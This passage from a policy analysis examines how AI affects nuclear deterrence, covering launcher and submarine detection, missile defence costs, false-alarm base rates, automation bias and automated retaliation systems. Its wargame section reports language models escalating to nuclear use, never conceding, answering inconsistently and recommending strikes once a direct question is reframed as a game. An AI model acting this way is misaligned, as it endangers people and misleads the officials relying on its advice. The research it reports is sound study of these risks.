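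In the calculation for 100 launchers, some almost always survive because the attacker's failures are assumed to be independent. Suppose instead that the whole attack relies on one data link, which works 90 per cent of the time, and that the attacker destroys every launcher whenever the link works. Ten launchers still survive on average, but the chance of losing all 100 is now 90 per cent.

AI could make an attack more likely to destroy either all of a state's mobile missile launchers or none of them. A model that had learned to detect launchers under one type of camouflage would detect them at every site that used it, while a fault in the model could cause it to miss every launcher. The defender's launchers may also share a weakness. If ten launchers survive but all get their orders through one communications link that the attack has broken, they cannot retaliate.

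The attacker would struggle to find out before a strike how its failures were related. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, stress, as Fearon does, that nobody can test a first strike in advance. In a November 2025 interview with Rodriguez, they asked whether a president would believe an adviser who said that an AI system had found all of China's nuclear weapons, and then launch hundreds of warheads on that basis.

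### Finding mobile launchers

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think AI is well suited to finding mobile launchers. The United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides plenty of pictures for training a model to recognise them. A model that could not find a launcher might still narrow the area other sensors had to search.

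The sensors have also improved. Lieber and Press recall that the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Since then, the United States has acquired better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can send their data to commanders much faster. Horowitz describes how drones could watch launchers continuously while algorithms combined their data with other intelligence almost in real time.

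He objects that locating a launcher at one moment is not enough. The attacker must follow many launchers at once across a large country, send their positions to its weapons and hit them before they move, while the defender tries to hide them. Drones could do this more easily over a small country with weak air defences than over China or Russia.

Many of the defender's countermeasures are cheap. Lalwani suggests covering roads with netting and building decoys that look and behave like launchers. Crews can also use tunnels, drive faster or move when they expect a gap in satellite coverage.

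In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007), of Tsinghua University, examined whether a proposed American network of radar satellites could follow China's DF-31 missiles. Li doubted that the network could track them continuously if China took countermeasures, but also concluded that the missiles might not survive a nuclear attack because the American arsenal was so large. An attacker with enough warheads can make up for poor tracking by hitting every area where a launcher might be.

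AI can also help the side that is hiding. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, has argued since at least 2019 that deception may be one of AI's most important military uses. A defender could generate false radio traffic, or design decoys to fool the kind of model an enemy is likely to use. The attacker would then have to strike more targets with less confidence in each. But a state that hides its weapons well also makes it harder for others to verify how many it has, which is a drawback for stability.

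A major advance in image analysis would matter most to North Korea and Pakistan, which have less land in which to hide their launchers. Russia and China have far more space, but mobility alone does not guarantee that their launchers are safe.

### Finding submarines

Seawater absorbs light and most radio waves, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound. Modern missile submarines are very quiet. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic.

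Some researchers expect the oceans to become transparent anyway. *Transparent Oceans?*, written by Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues for the Australian National University, judged this likely by the 2050s and warned that submarines might be unable to counter the new detection methods. Pimpale describes one way this could happen. Radar satellites can sometimes detect a moving submarine's surface wake. Satellites carrying lidar, which measures distance with pulses of light, might find even a stationary submarine as deep as 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow the submarine.

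China is developing a large undersea sensor network called "Transparent Ocean", which Horowitz (2026) describes in *China's Undersea Strategy*, his testimony to a congressional commission. It would connect seabed sensors, relay buoys, ships, aircraft and satellites to an AI system that Chinese military writings call the "Deep Blue Brain". The programme is still in research and prototyping. Horowitz thinks AI is unlikely to make the oceans transparent, but he expects the sensors to threaten American attack submarines in waters close to China, such as the Taiwan Strait. American missile submarines, however, do not need to enter those waters.

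Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, illustrates how long a search would take with an example in which ten American attack submarines look for five Russian or Chinese missile submarines in about three million square kilometres of sea. Two attack submarines search each of five known patrol areas at 10 km/h. Each detects anything within 10 kilometres, so it sweeps a strip 20 kilometres wide, and a pair covers 2 × 20 × 10 = 400 square kilometres an hour.

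Each patrol area is 600,000 square kilometres, so a full sweep takes 1,500 hours, or about 63 days. That would find every submarine that stayed still, but moving submarines can enter water that the searchers have already covered. The searchers then need about 180 days to have a 95 per cent chance of finding each one, and the chance of finding all five in that time is 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent. After 60 days, the chance of finding all five is about 10 per cent.

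Stefanick favours the searchers by assuming that they never raise a false alarm and face no resistance. American patrol areas are roughly ten times as large, so a similar search for American submarines would take about ten times as long.

A small underwater drone cannot carry enough energy to follow a nuclear submarine for months, so another drone would have to take over the tracking. Stefanick generously assumes that drones could signal one another over 10 kilometres without being heard. Covering 10 million square kilometres at that spacing would take about 100,000 drones at sea, with many more under repair or in transit. Better AI could help each drone steer and listen, but it would not let quiet signals travel much further.

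AI could extract more information from the sensors that navies already have. Neural networks can help classify sounds, especially when engineers combine them with models of how sound travels through the ocean. Their performance still falls when the signal is weak compared with the background noise. A detection system that is too sensitive also overwhelms its users with false alarms. A network that made a million decisions an hour and wrongly reported a submarine once in every 100,000 would produce ten false alarms an hour.

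Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, reached a similar conclusion after examining quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics. He found that only using AI to process passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound, offered a real improvement, and he considers that improvement evolutionary. He thinks a serious threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Ocean warming may also be making submarines harder to find. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that it is shortening the distance at which sonar can detect them in most of the areas studied.

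Much of the same technology also protects submarines. A navy can maintain sensors more easily near its own coast than across a distant ocean, and it can record years of sound there to train its models. It can then use the sensors and models to find enemy submarines that try to follow its own. A decoy can be as simple as an underwater loudspeaker playing a recording of a submarine.

The risk varies by navy. Lieber and Press note that the United States trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine during some periods of the Cold War. Russian and Chinese submarines still leave from ports near American allies, and both countries rely on ships, aircraft and mines to protect them in waters close to home. American and British submarines soon reach the open ocean, though Britain usually has only one on patrol.

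The case for resilience is stronger for submarines than for mobile launchers because it depends more on physics than on the quality of today's software. Winter-Levy accepts that advanced AI might invent an unforeseen method of finding submarines, and Horowitz says the danger would grow if AI, batteries and communications improved faster than most experts expect. But a new method would still need sensors in or above the water, and a rival would probably notice anyone building enough of them to cover an ocean.

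### Missile defence and Golden Dome

An attacker that failed to destroy a few weapons might hope to shoot down the missiles launched in retaliation. Missile defence therefore matters to the attacker's decision, even when it could not stop a full attack.

Golden Dome is President Trump's planned missile shield for the United States. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) says it is meant to defend against limited attacks, including attempts to kill the country's leaders. In May 2026, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a national shield of this kind would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Trump had originally said $175 billion. Hussein (2026) reports that the CBO priced "one illustrative approach" rather than a specific administration plan.

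More than 60 per cent of the $1.2 trillion estimate for Golden Dome pays for 7,800 interceptors in orbit, which could engage only ten missiles at once, according to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. It takes this many because satellites in low orbit keep moving around the Earth, so most are far from the launch site at any moment. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) explains that engineers use an "absentee ratio" to work out how many they need. In the CBO's example, the United States needs 780 interceptors in orbit for each missile it can engage at once.

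The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) adds that atmospheric drag could bring the interceptors down within about five years, so the government would have to keep replacing them. In the same article, the missile defence expert Tom Karako points out that the CBO had to assume the number and type of interceptors the system would need. A different design could change the cost considerably.

AI could help with a missile shield's software, which must connect many sensors to many weapons, tell warheads from decoys and assign interceptors within minutes. Golden Dome's first large tests checked its command software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). But software cannot keep a satellite in low orbit above a missile field, because the satellite moves constantly relative to the ground.

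The orbital part of the CBO's system would cost more than $70 billion for each missile it can engage at once. Russia or China could add a missile for a tiny fraction of that. Pimpale thinks AI could reverse this imbalance by the mid-2030s, because a state with a large lead could automate much of the engineering and paperwork that make military hardware expensive. If an interceptor cost $100,000 instead of $10 million and an enemy missile still cost $1 million, defence would become cheaper than attack.

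That would be a hundredfold fall in the price of an interceptor, and Pimpale's own evidence does not support even a tenfold fall without cheaper manufacturing. Production accounts for 31 to 51 per cent of spending at the two launch companies Pimpale examined, so even if AI made all their research and administration free, they would still spend about a third to a half of what they do now. AI might also cut the cost of parts and factory work, but someone would still have to build, test and launch thousands of interceptors, and rivals would see the launches.

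A limited shield matters more after a first strike. If ten launchers survive and each fires one missile, a system that can engage ten at once, with an independent 90 per cent chance of stopping each, would stop them all about 35 per cent of the time. Any missile with several warheads or good decoys would lower those odds. The CBO said its example system could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack. *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, also reports the office's view that the strategic effects depend on how capable an adversary thinks the shield is and how that adversary responds.

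The shield may never reach that size. In November 2026, a Republican-led Senate committee cut Trump's $17 billion request for it in a draft bill (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). Foreign planners may not wait to find out, because new missiles and silos take years to build.

### Why believing in vulnerability is enough

A state cannot easily check whether a rival can find its weapons. It would notice a large undersea sensor network or thousands of orbiting interceptors, but, as Winter-Levy points out, it might not notice if the rival suddenly got better at analysing data it already collects. Cautious planners will therefore tend to overreact, because building unneeded silos only wastes money, whereas missing a real threat could leave their country without a deterrent.

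Timing could make this worse. If AI improves faster than governments can adapt their forces, a state may be vulnerable for a year or two before its countermeasures are ready. Its rival would know the opportunity was temporary, and both would have a reason to hurry.

The possible reactions differ in how dangerous they are. Decoys, tunnels and quieter submarines make a first strike harder without threatening anyone. More mobile missiles also make a first strike harder, but they add to the arsenal a rival has to fear. More silos force an attacker to use more warheads, but if the new missiles are accurate and carry several warheads each, they can look like preparation for a first strike.

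If a state already has good sensors, adopting launch on warning is faster and cheaper than building new forces. An attacker can then no longer count on destroying the state's missiles in their silos, but a false alarm becomes far more dangerous. Pimpale expects states to expand their arsenals and rely more on launch on warning as soon as they believe AI may weaken their deterrent, well before anyone can disarm them. A state that felt especially exposed might also consider delegating the decision to launch.

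### What China, Russia, India and Pakistan have done

China's behaviour fits this pattern best. General Cotton told senators that the country's three new silo fields contain 320 silos. He expected China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, many of them at higher readiness. The Pentagon reports that China is developing an "early warning counterstrike" capability, which amounts to launch on warning.

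Silos make more sense if China plans to launch its missiles before enemy warheads arrive, or wants to make the enemy use up warheads, than if it only wants to hide the missiles. Aiming two warheads at each of the 320 silos would take 640, more than a third of the warheads the United States has deployed.

It is much harder to show that AI is the reason for China's nuclear build-up. Independent researchers found the silo fields in satellite images in 2021, before today's language models existed. An official American account, republished by the National Institute for Public Policy (2024), says Chinese leaders have called the expansion necessary for "great power status" and may also want to deter the United States from intervening in the region. By 2007, Chinese experts were worried about satellites tracking their launchers, and by 2018 they were worried about AI doing so. Fear that the launchers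 would be found probably contributed to the build-up, but AI was at most a small part of that fear when construction began.

Russia adopted similar measures for reasons other than AI. The Soviet Union could launch on warning and had mobile intercontinental missiles by the 1980s. When Putin presented several new nuclear weapons in March 2018, including the Poseidon torpedo, he described them as a response to American missile defences. Better American software could strengthen that motive, but Russia would probably have kept the same forces without it.

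In March 2024 India tested a long-range missile that can carry several warheads, and it has been adding missile submarines. Both weapons are useful against China, which has a much larger arsenal and is building missile defences. Neither India nor Pakistan is known to have satellites that can detect a missile launch, and missile flight times between them are so short that launch on warning would be very difficult. There is no public evidence that either country has adopted launch on warning because of AI.

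In 2017, before India or Pakistan had a national AI strategy, Pakistan tested a cruise missile for submarines and a missile designed to carry several warheads, which it said was meant to overcome missile defences in the region. SIPRI estimates that Pakistan's stockpile has stayed at about 170 warheads since 2023. Pakistan may lack the material or money to build more, but its arsenal so far shows no sign of a rush to respond to Indian AI.

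## AI in missile warning and advice to leaders

A state that plans to launch on warning depends on its sensors and on the officers who interpret their data. AI could do some of that interpretation and shape the advice that leaders get before and after an alarm. Specialists discuss using it for strategic warning (detecting an attack and judging whether it is real), decision support (summarising intelligence, estimating an enemy's intentions and drawing up options) and targeting (choosing what to hit and with which weapon). These uses overlap. For example, a program that combines satellite and radar data for a warning officer can also show planners where enemy launchers are.

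### What is in use and what is planned

American warning systems already detect and track missiles semi-automatically, and human operators then judge whether there is a threat (Agahi, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, 2026). Much of this automation is older than machine learning. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force to reduce the number of false tracks that operators see. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile.

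A more ambitious tool is still at the planning stage. It would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and point out connections analysts miss. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings in commercial technology, was seeking such a tool in September 2026. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, described the aim as AI that can "cut through the confusion of missile defense".

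The evidence of AI use in conventional war is firmer. During the 2026 US-Israeli war against Iran, the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets much faster than before. On 28 February a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi uses the case to warn against acting on AI-generated assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them. Faster targeting leaves less time to catch mistakes, whether they come from the software or from an out-of-date file.

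*Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is giving AI in nuclear operations a lower priority than AI for planning, intelligence and office work, though some nuclear projects continue, such as using AI to protect command networks from hackers. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its command system.

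This seems to contradict SIPRI's statement that AI already contributes to many nuclear command systems, but the two may rely on different definitions. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command. A program that predicts when one of them will need a spare part counts as AI in nuclear command only under a broad definition.

Shanahan worries more about AI that influences nuclear decisions indirectly. An analyst might use a language model to summarise reports of a rival's troop movements, and a superior might copy the summary into a briefing for the officers who prepare nuclear options. Those officers would not know that a model wrote part of it. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in such assessments. The danger has probably grown since he wrote, because the Pentagon has set out to give three million staff access to the leading commercial models.

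| Use | Documented | Planned or in development | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic warning | Semi-automated tracking, with people judging the result | Software to remove false tracks; a tool to combine many kinds of data | Similar work in China and Russia |
| Decision support | Intelligence analysis and planning in the Iran war | AI agents for battle management | Model-written summaries reaching nuclear planners |
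| Targeting | Identifying conventional targets in Iran and Gaza | Faster links from sensors to weapons | Any role in choosing nuclear targets |

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* describes AI as already entering targeting and decision support across the nuclear enterprise, but its examples are the conventional wars in Ukraine and Iran. The organisation wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out independent reviews of how its systems could fail, and to include AI in those reviews. This proposal applies whether or not AI has already entered those systems.

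### The Petrov incident

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new Oko warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, had only minutes to tell his superiors what was happening. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable, but he correctly reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the false alarm.

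Petrov later said that he had been far from certain. He had reasoned that a real American attack would involve hundreds of missiles rather than five. He also knew that the satellite system was new, and the ground radars had detected nothing. He relied most on his understanding of how the United States would fight a war, which satellites could not provide.

Stanislav Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and historians disagree about how close the 1983 false alarm came to causing war, since Soviet leaders might also have waited for radar confirmation. Horowitz points out that Oko, the Soviet satellite warning system, used no machine learning. The incident matters for AI because a person with other knowledge assessed the computer's warning before reporting it up the chain of command. If officials came to trust a better system completely, they might remove that person, or the person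 might stop questioning its warnings.

### What an alarm means

Even an excellent warning system can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system detects 99.9 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 100,000, or about once in 274 years. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in ten million, about 99 per cent of the system's alarms will be false.

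Over ten billion such days, there would be 1,000 attacks. The system would catch 999 of them and raise about 100,000 false alarms, so about 1 per cent of its roughly 101,000 alarms would be real attacks.

If a crisis raised the chance of attack to one in 1,000 each day, a million such days would bring 1,000 attacks. The system would detect 999 of them and raise about ten false alarms. Although its accuracy had not changed, about 99 per cent of its alarms would now signal real attacks.

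| Chance of attack that day | Chance that an alarm means attack |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | About 1 per cent |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 50 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 99 per cent |

The probability that an alarm is real therefore depends heavily on how likely an attack was before the alarm, which sensors cannot measure. If a leader puts that chance at one in 1,000 when it is really one in 100,000, an alarm will make them 99 per cent sure of an attack when the true probability is 50 per cent. Fear or bad intelligence can cause this mistake. The false-alarm rate may also rise in a crisis, because armies move, hold exercises and jam each other's signals. If it rose to one day in 1,000, an alarm would be right only half the time, even if the chance of attack was one in 1,000.

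On ordinary days, engineers can do more good by preventing false alarms than by catching the last few attacks. Raising the detection rate from 99.9 to 100 per cent would barely change the 1 per cent probability that an alarm is real, while cutting false alarms to a tenth would raise it to about 9 per cent. This favours software like Northrop Grumman's, provided it does not also discard real missiles.

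A second kind of sensor helps much more. Suppose a radar confirms 99.9 per cent of real attacks but only one in 1,000 of the satellites' false alarms. On an ordinary day, an alarm from both would be real about 91 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for the satellites alone. That gain depends on the two sensors failing for unrelated reasons. If one AI model interprets both, a flaw in the model could make both wrong at once, and the officer would mistake a single error for two independent warnings.

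### Training a model on attacks that never happened

No country has ever suffered a large nuclear missile attack, so there are no recordings of one to train a warning model on. Horowitz notes that engineers would have to use simulated attacks instead, which raises the risk of hidden flaws, and that an enemy or a third party might hack or deceive the model.

The shortage of data is worse for some tasks than for others. Armed forces have recorded many missile tests, space launches and conventional missile attacks, so a model can learn what a launch looks like. Agahi describes how software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles. Sensors also produce data every day, which makes it easier to train a model to recognise a faulty sensor. But a model cannot learn from experience whether a launch begins a nuclear war. That depends on the political and military situation,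 which Agahi doubts AI would understand well enough.

A simulation also contains its designers' assumptions about how an enemy would attack. If every simulated attack has hundreds of missiles, the model may learn to classify a launch of five as a false alarm. Petrov also assumed that a real attack would be large, and he would have been wrong if the United States had planned to open a war with a few missiles aimed at Soviet command posts.

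To be 95 per cent confident from testing that a missile-warning system raises false alarms on fewer than one day in 100,000, engineers would have to run it for about 300,000 days, more than 800 years, without a false alarm. They can run simulated days much faster, but those tests show how the system behaves in simulation, not necessarily in real use.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence or one's own judgement. Psychologists have studied it in the laboratory since the 1990s, mostly with tasks taken from aviation and industry. Horowitz cites several of these experiments.

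In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to monitor gauges in a simple flight simulator. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid did not report a problem, students using it noticed the problem about 59 per cent of the time, compared with about 97 per cent for students working without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though accurate gauges in front of them contradicted it.

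Experience offers limited protection against trusting false automated warnings. In a 1998 experiment led by Mosier, professional pilots in a simulator shut down an engine because of a false fire warning that no other instrument supported. Some later remembered other signs of a fire that had never appeared.

Training and accountability can reduce overreliance on automated advice. In 2008 Elin Bahner and colleagues had 24 people run a simulated industrial plant with an automated adviser. Those who had seen the adviser fail during training checked its later advice more carefully, though not always carefully enough. Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer errors when they expected to answer for the accuracy of their decisions.

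None of these people was deciding whether a nuclear attack had begun. A warning officer has far more reason to be careful, but also less time and more stress, and Shanahan expects time pressure and stress to make automation bias worse. A crew could also make the opposite error, learning to ignore alarms because every one it has seen was false. Horowitz describes a "trust gap", a later stage in a technology's life when people trust it less than they should, often because they remember its early failures.

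### Whether faster detection gives leaders more time

AI could also make a hasty launch less likely. If software identifies an attack sooner, leaders have longer to decide what to do. For example, if officers took three minutes to assess a warning and software took one, a president who had ten minutes to decide would instead have twelve. Horowitz thinks the extra time could allow more deliberate thought, and so reduce the pressure to launch because of a false alarm.

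He adds that armed forces want their weapons to work and to stay under their control. They test equipment strictly, and the difficulty of proving AI reliable has held back its adoption in the US military. People also make mistakes, especially when they are tired or poorly trained, so a good system could prevent some errors as well as cause others.

The extra two minutes help if an officer spends them comparing the warning with radar data and recent diplomatic reports, but not if commanders come to expect an answer two minutes earlier. The Nuclear Threat Initiative fears something similar, that decisions will move so fast that people have to rely on AI to keep up. The Pentagon's general preference for speed makes that outcome more plausible, but there is no public evidence that it has happened in a warning centre.

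### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have studied what advice language models would give by having them play national leaders. In an influential early experiment, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) put models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2 in charge of eight invented countries. The models chose from actions ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. All the models escalated to some degree, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), but peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and nuclear attacks were rare. A 2025 study of 12 newer models had similar results.

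*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts and made different choices when the scenario changed. The game offered no nuclear options.

*AI Arms and Influence*, by Payne (2026) of King's College London, reports the best-known recent experiment. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

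In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They received descriptions of the actions but not their positions on Payne's scale. Whoever took the more aggressive action usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

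Payne reports that models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and attacks. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender.

| Model | Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use or higher | All-out nuclear wars |
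|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86 per cent | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79 per cent | One, which it chose |
| GPT-5.2 | 64 per cent | Two, both through the game's accident rule |

GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline and lost all of them, but in games with one it escalated much further and won 75 per cent. Payne concludes that a model that seems restrained in one test may not be restrained in another.

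### How much of the escalation came from the game

The game's rules encouraged escalation. A player who made a concession while the other attacked lost ground, so a model that never conceded may have been responding to the scoring. Some scenarios encouraged escalation more strongly. In one, Payne told the models that the enemy might launch within hours and that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". A human player who believed this might also have fired first.

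Still, the rules did not force nuclear use. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a scenario without a deadline, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond hinting at using nuclear weapons. Differences between the models therefore also affected the outcomes.

Payne's accident rule also favoured escalation. When a model took a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more aggressive. The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* counts 46 such accidents and objects that none of them made an action milder. Accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. Payne acknowledges this, but some of his totals still include those wars.

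The 95 per cent figure may also include a few games in which nobody fired a nuclear weapon. Payne counts every action from a limited nuclear strike upwards as tactical use, but two of the higher steps are threats to destroy cities.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), of the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, used a different design. Their models could propose any move and had no set goal, and they found ways out of a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states. The models again avoided war when League and Dawson gave one side more tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when one side had orders to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suspect that the goal caused the escalation, but they ran each version only a few times and accept that they cannot prove it.

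Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute the models' failure to de-escalate to their training data instead. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence requires it. Officials usually express their doubts in private, so models have much less text about backing down to learn from. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training otherwise identical models on different texts.

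The largest test so far had more reassuring results. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to questions based on 151 scenarios. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, but chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

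Both experiments used GPT-5.2, so its very different results must come largely from how the experiments were designed. Some of the gap arises because a small chance of nuclear use in each turn adds up over a game. If each of two players had a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons in every turn, about 45 per cent of 15-turn games would include nuclear use (1 − 0.98³⁰). The rest of the gap probably comes from Payne's scoring, his scenarios and the way each side's moves provoked the other.

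### From a game to a headquarters

None of these experiments shows how a government would use a language model. No government is known to have proposed letting one decide on nuclear war. Headquarters staff would more likely give a model their own instructions and secret documents, then ask it to summarise reports, criticise a plan or suggest what an enemy might do next. Officers would then discuss the answer. Jensen and colleagues warn that a model set up this way may behave differently from the ones they tested.

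The models may also behave differently because they are in a game. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same choice was a move in an academic game. Some also recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese rather than English, although the language has no bearing on strategy.

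Human behaviour in a nuclear war is no easier to establish, because no two nuclear-armed states have fought one. Panda and Reddie note that people in wargames also seem readier to use nuclear weapons than real leaders have been. A model that behaved like human players would therefore not necessarily behave like a president.

The models' inconsistent answers are the most worrying result for a staff officer. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and a model gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear threat or attack in some runs and something milder in others. Averaged across the models, nuclear options made up 31 per cent of answers when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States, though some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

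An officer who asked a model only once would see one confident answer, with no sign that the next might differ. Combined with automation bias, this inconsistency could matter more than a model's average aggressiveness. Researchers could test this by giving experienced officers the same crisis with and without a model's advice, making some of the advice wrong, and counting how often the officers followed it.

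## When a state might automate retaliation

Warnings and advice are useful only if a leader survives to act on them. A decapitation attack kills a country's leaders or cuts their links to the missile crews. A government that fears such an attack can let more people order a launch, prepare orders in advance, or hand part of the decision to a machine.

Each new British prime minister writes a letter to the commanders of the missile submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The letters stay sealed in safes on board. Orders written in advance suit submarines better than missiles on land, because submarines are hidden and their crews can wait.

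Every nuclear-armed state wants its weapons always to fire when the leader orders it and never to fire otherwise. Shawn Rostker, in a chapter of *On the Horizon* (Ahmed, Badu and colleagues, 2025), calls this the "always/never dilemma". Automation makes retaliation more certain but adds ways for it to happen by mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an automatic system would misfire once in 1,000 years of operation. The chance of an accidental launch would be about 3 per cent if a state left the system on for 30 years, but about one in 26,000 if the state switched it on only for a two-week crisis. Misfires are probably more likely in a crisis, but the case for keeping such a system off in peacetime is still strong.

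### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union built the best-known example, Perimeter, also called Dead Hand. According to Blair (1993), its designers began work in the 1970s because they feared that a sudden American strike would paralyse the Soviet arsenal. On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart in what looked like an ordinary test. The first was a command rocket that had transmitted the launch order to the second. Perimeter went on combat duty in 1985.

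Most accounts describe six steps:

1. Officials switch the system on during a crisis.
2. Sensors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory by measuring ground shocks, light, radiation and air pressure.
3. If they detect one, the system checks whether its communication links to the General Staff still work.
4. If the links work and no further signs of attack appear, the system shuts down after a time, because someone who can order retaliation is probably alive. HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, which repeats a 2009 account from the magazine *Wired*, puts the wait at 15 minutes to an hour.
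5. If the links are dead, authority to launch passes to officers in a protected bunker. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, says there were three.
6. Command rockets then fly over the country and broadcast launch codes to the surviving missiles, which can take off even if their crews are dead.

The main disagreement is about the fifth step. Blair wrote that Perimeter could launch thousands of warheads automatically once the top commanders were dead. Horowitz finds that in most accounts officers make the decision, but notes that people still dispute how the system worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. The evidence favours a system that kept people involved. Colonel Valery Yarynich, who helped to perfect Perimeter, is a good witness, and West Hawaii Today (2012) described it as "partially automatic". Soviet officials later said they had considered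 a fully automatic version and rejected it.

Yarynich also disputed that Perimeter was a doomsday machine. According to WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, he and another of *Wired*'s sources said it was meant to restrain Soviet leaders. A leader who knew that retaliation was certain could wait to see whether an alarm was false. This explanation fits Moscow's secrecy about the system, since Perimeter could reassure Soviet leaders without the enemy knowing about it, but could not deter an enemy that didn't know it existed.

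Blair said that Russia was still spending heavily on Perimeter in 1993, and the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system was on duty. Its present condition is unknown. The Soviet system followed fixed rules and used no machine learning.

### Poseidon and other uncrewed weapons

Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, automates the delivery of a warhead rather than the decision to use one. In theory it could wait near an enemy's coast for years. Horowitz describes a dispute over whether the weapon exists and how close it is to deployment. Putin announced in October 2025 that a Poseidon had left its carrier submarine and run on its own reactor. This makes the weapon harder to dismiss, but outsiders have not confirmed how well it works.

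No public evidence shows that Poseidon uses modern AI or can start an attack without a human order. But it would have to navigate without human control, because radio barely penetrates seawater. Even if a person authorised the launch, it might be impossible to recall the torpedo afterwards. At 100 km/h, a voyage of 6,000 km would take 60 hours, and the war might have ended by then.

Russian sources have also discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. The United States considered flying its B-21 bomber without a crew but chose to keep one for nuclear missions. Horowitz thinks states with few weapons might benefit from uncrewed aircraft or submarines, which could stay out for months and so be less likely to be destroyed in an attack on their bases. But most governments would not want such a weapon if it weakened their control.

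### North Korea's 2022 law

On 8 September 2022, North Korea adopted a law that gave Kim Jong Un sole authority over its nuclear weapons. If an attack endangers the command system, the law provides that "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following a plan decided in advance. South Korea and the United States have practised strikes on the North's leadership, and the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* interprets the clause as an attempt to deter such strikes.

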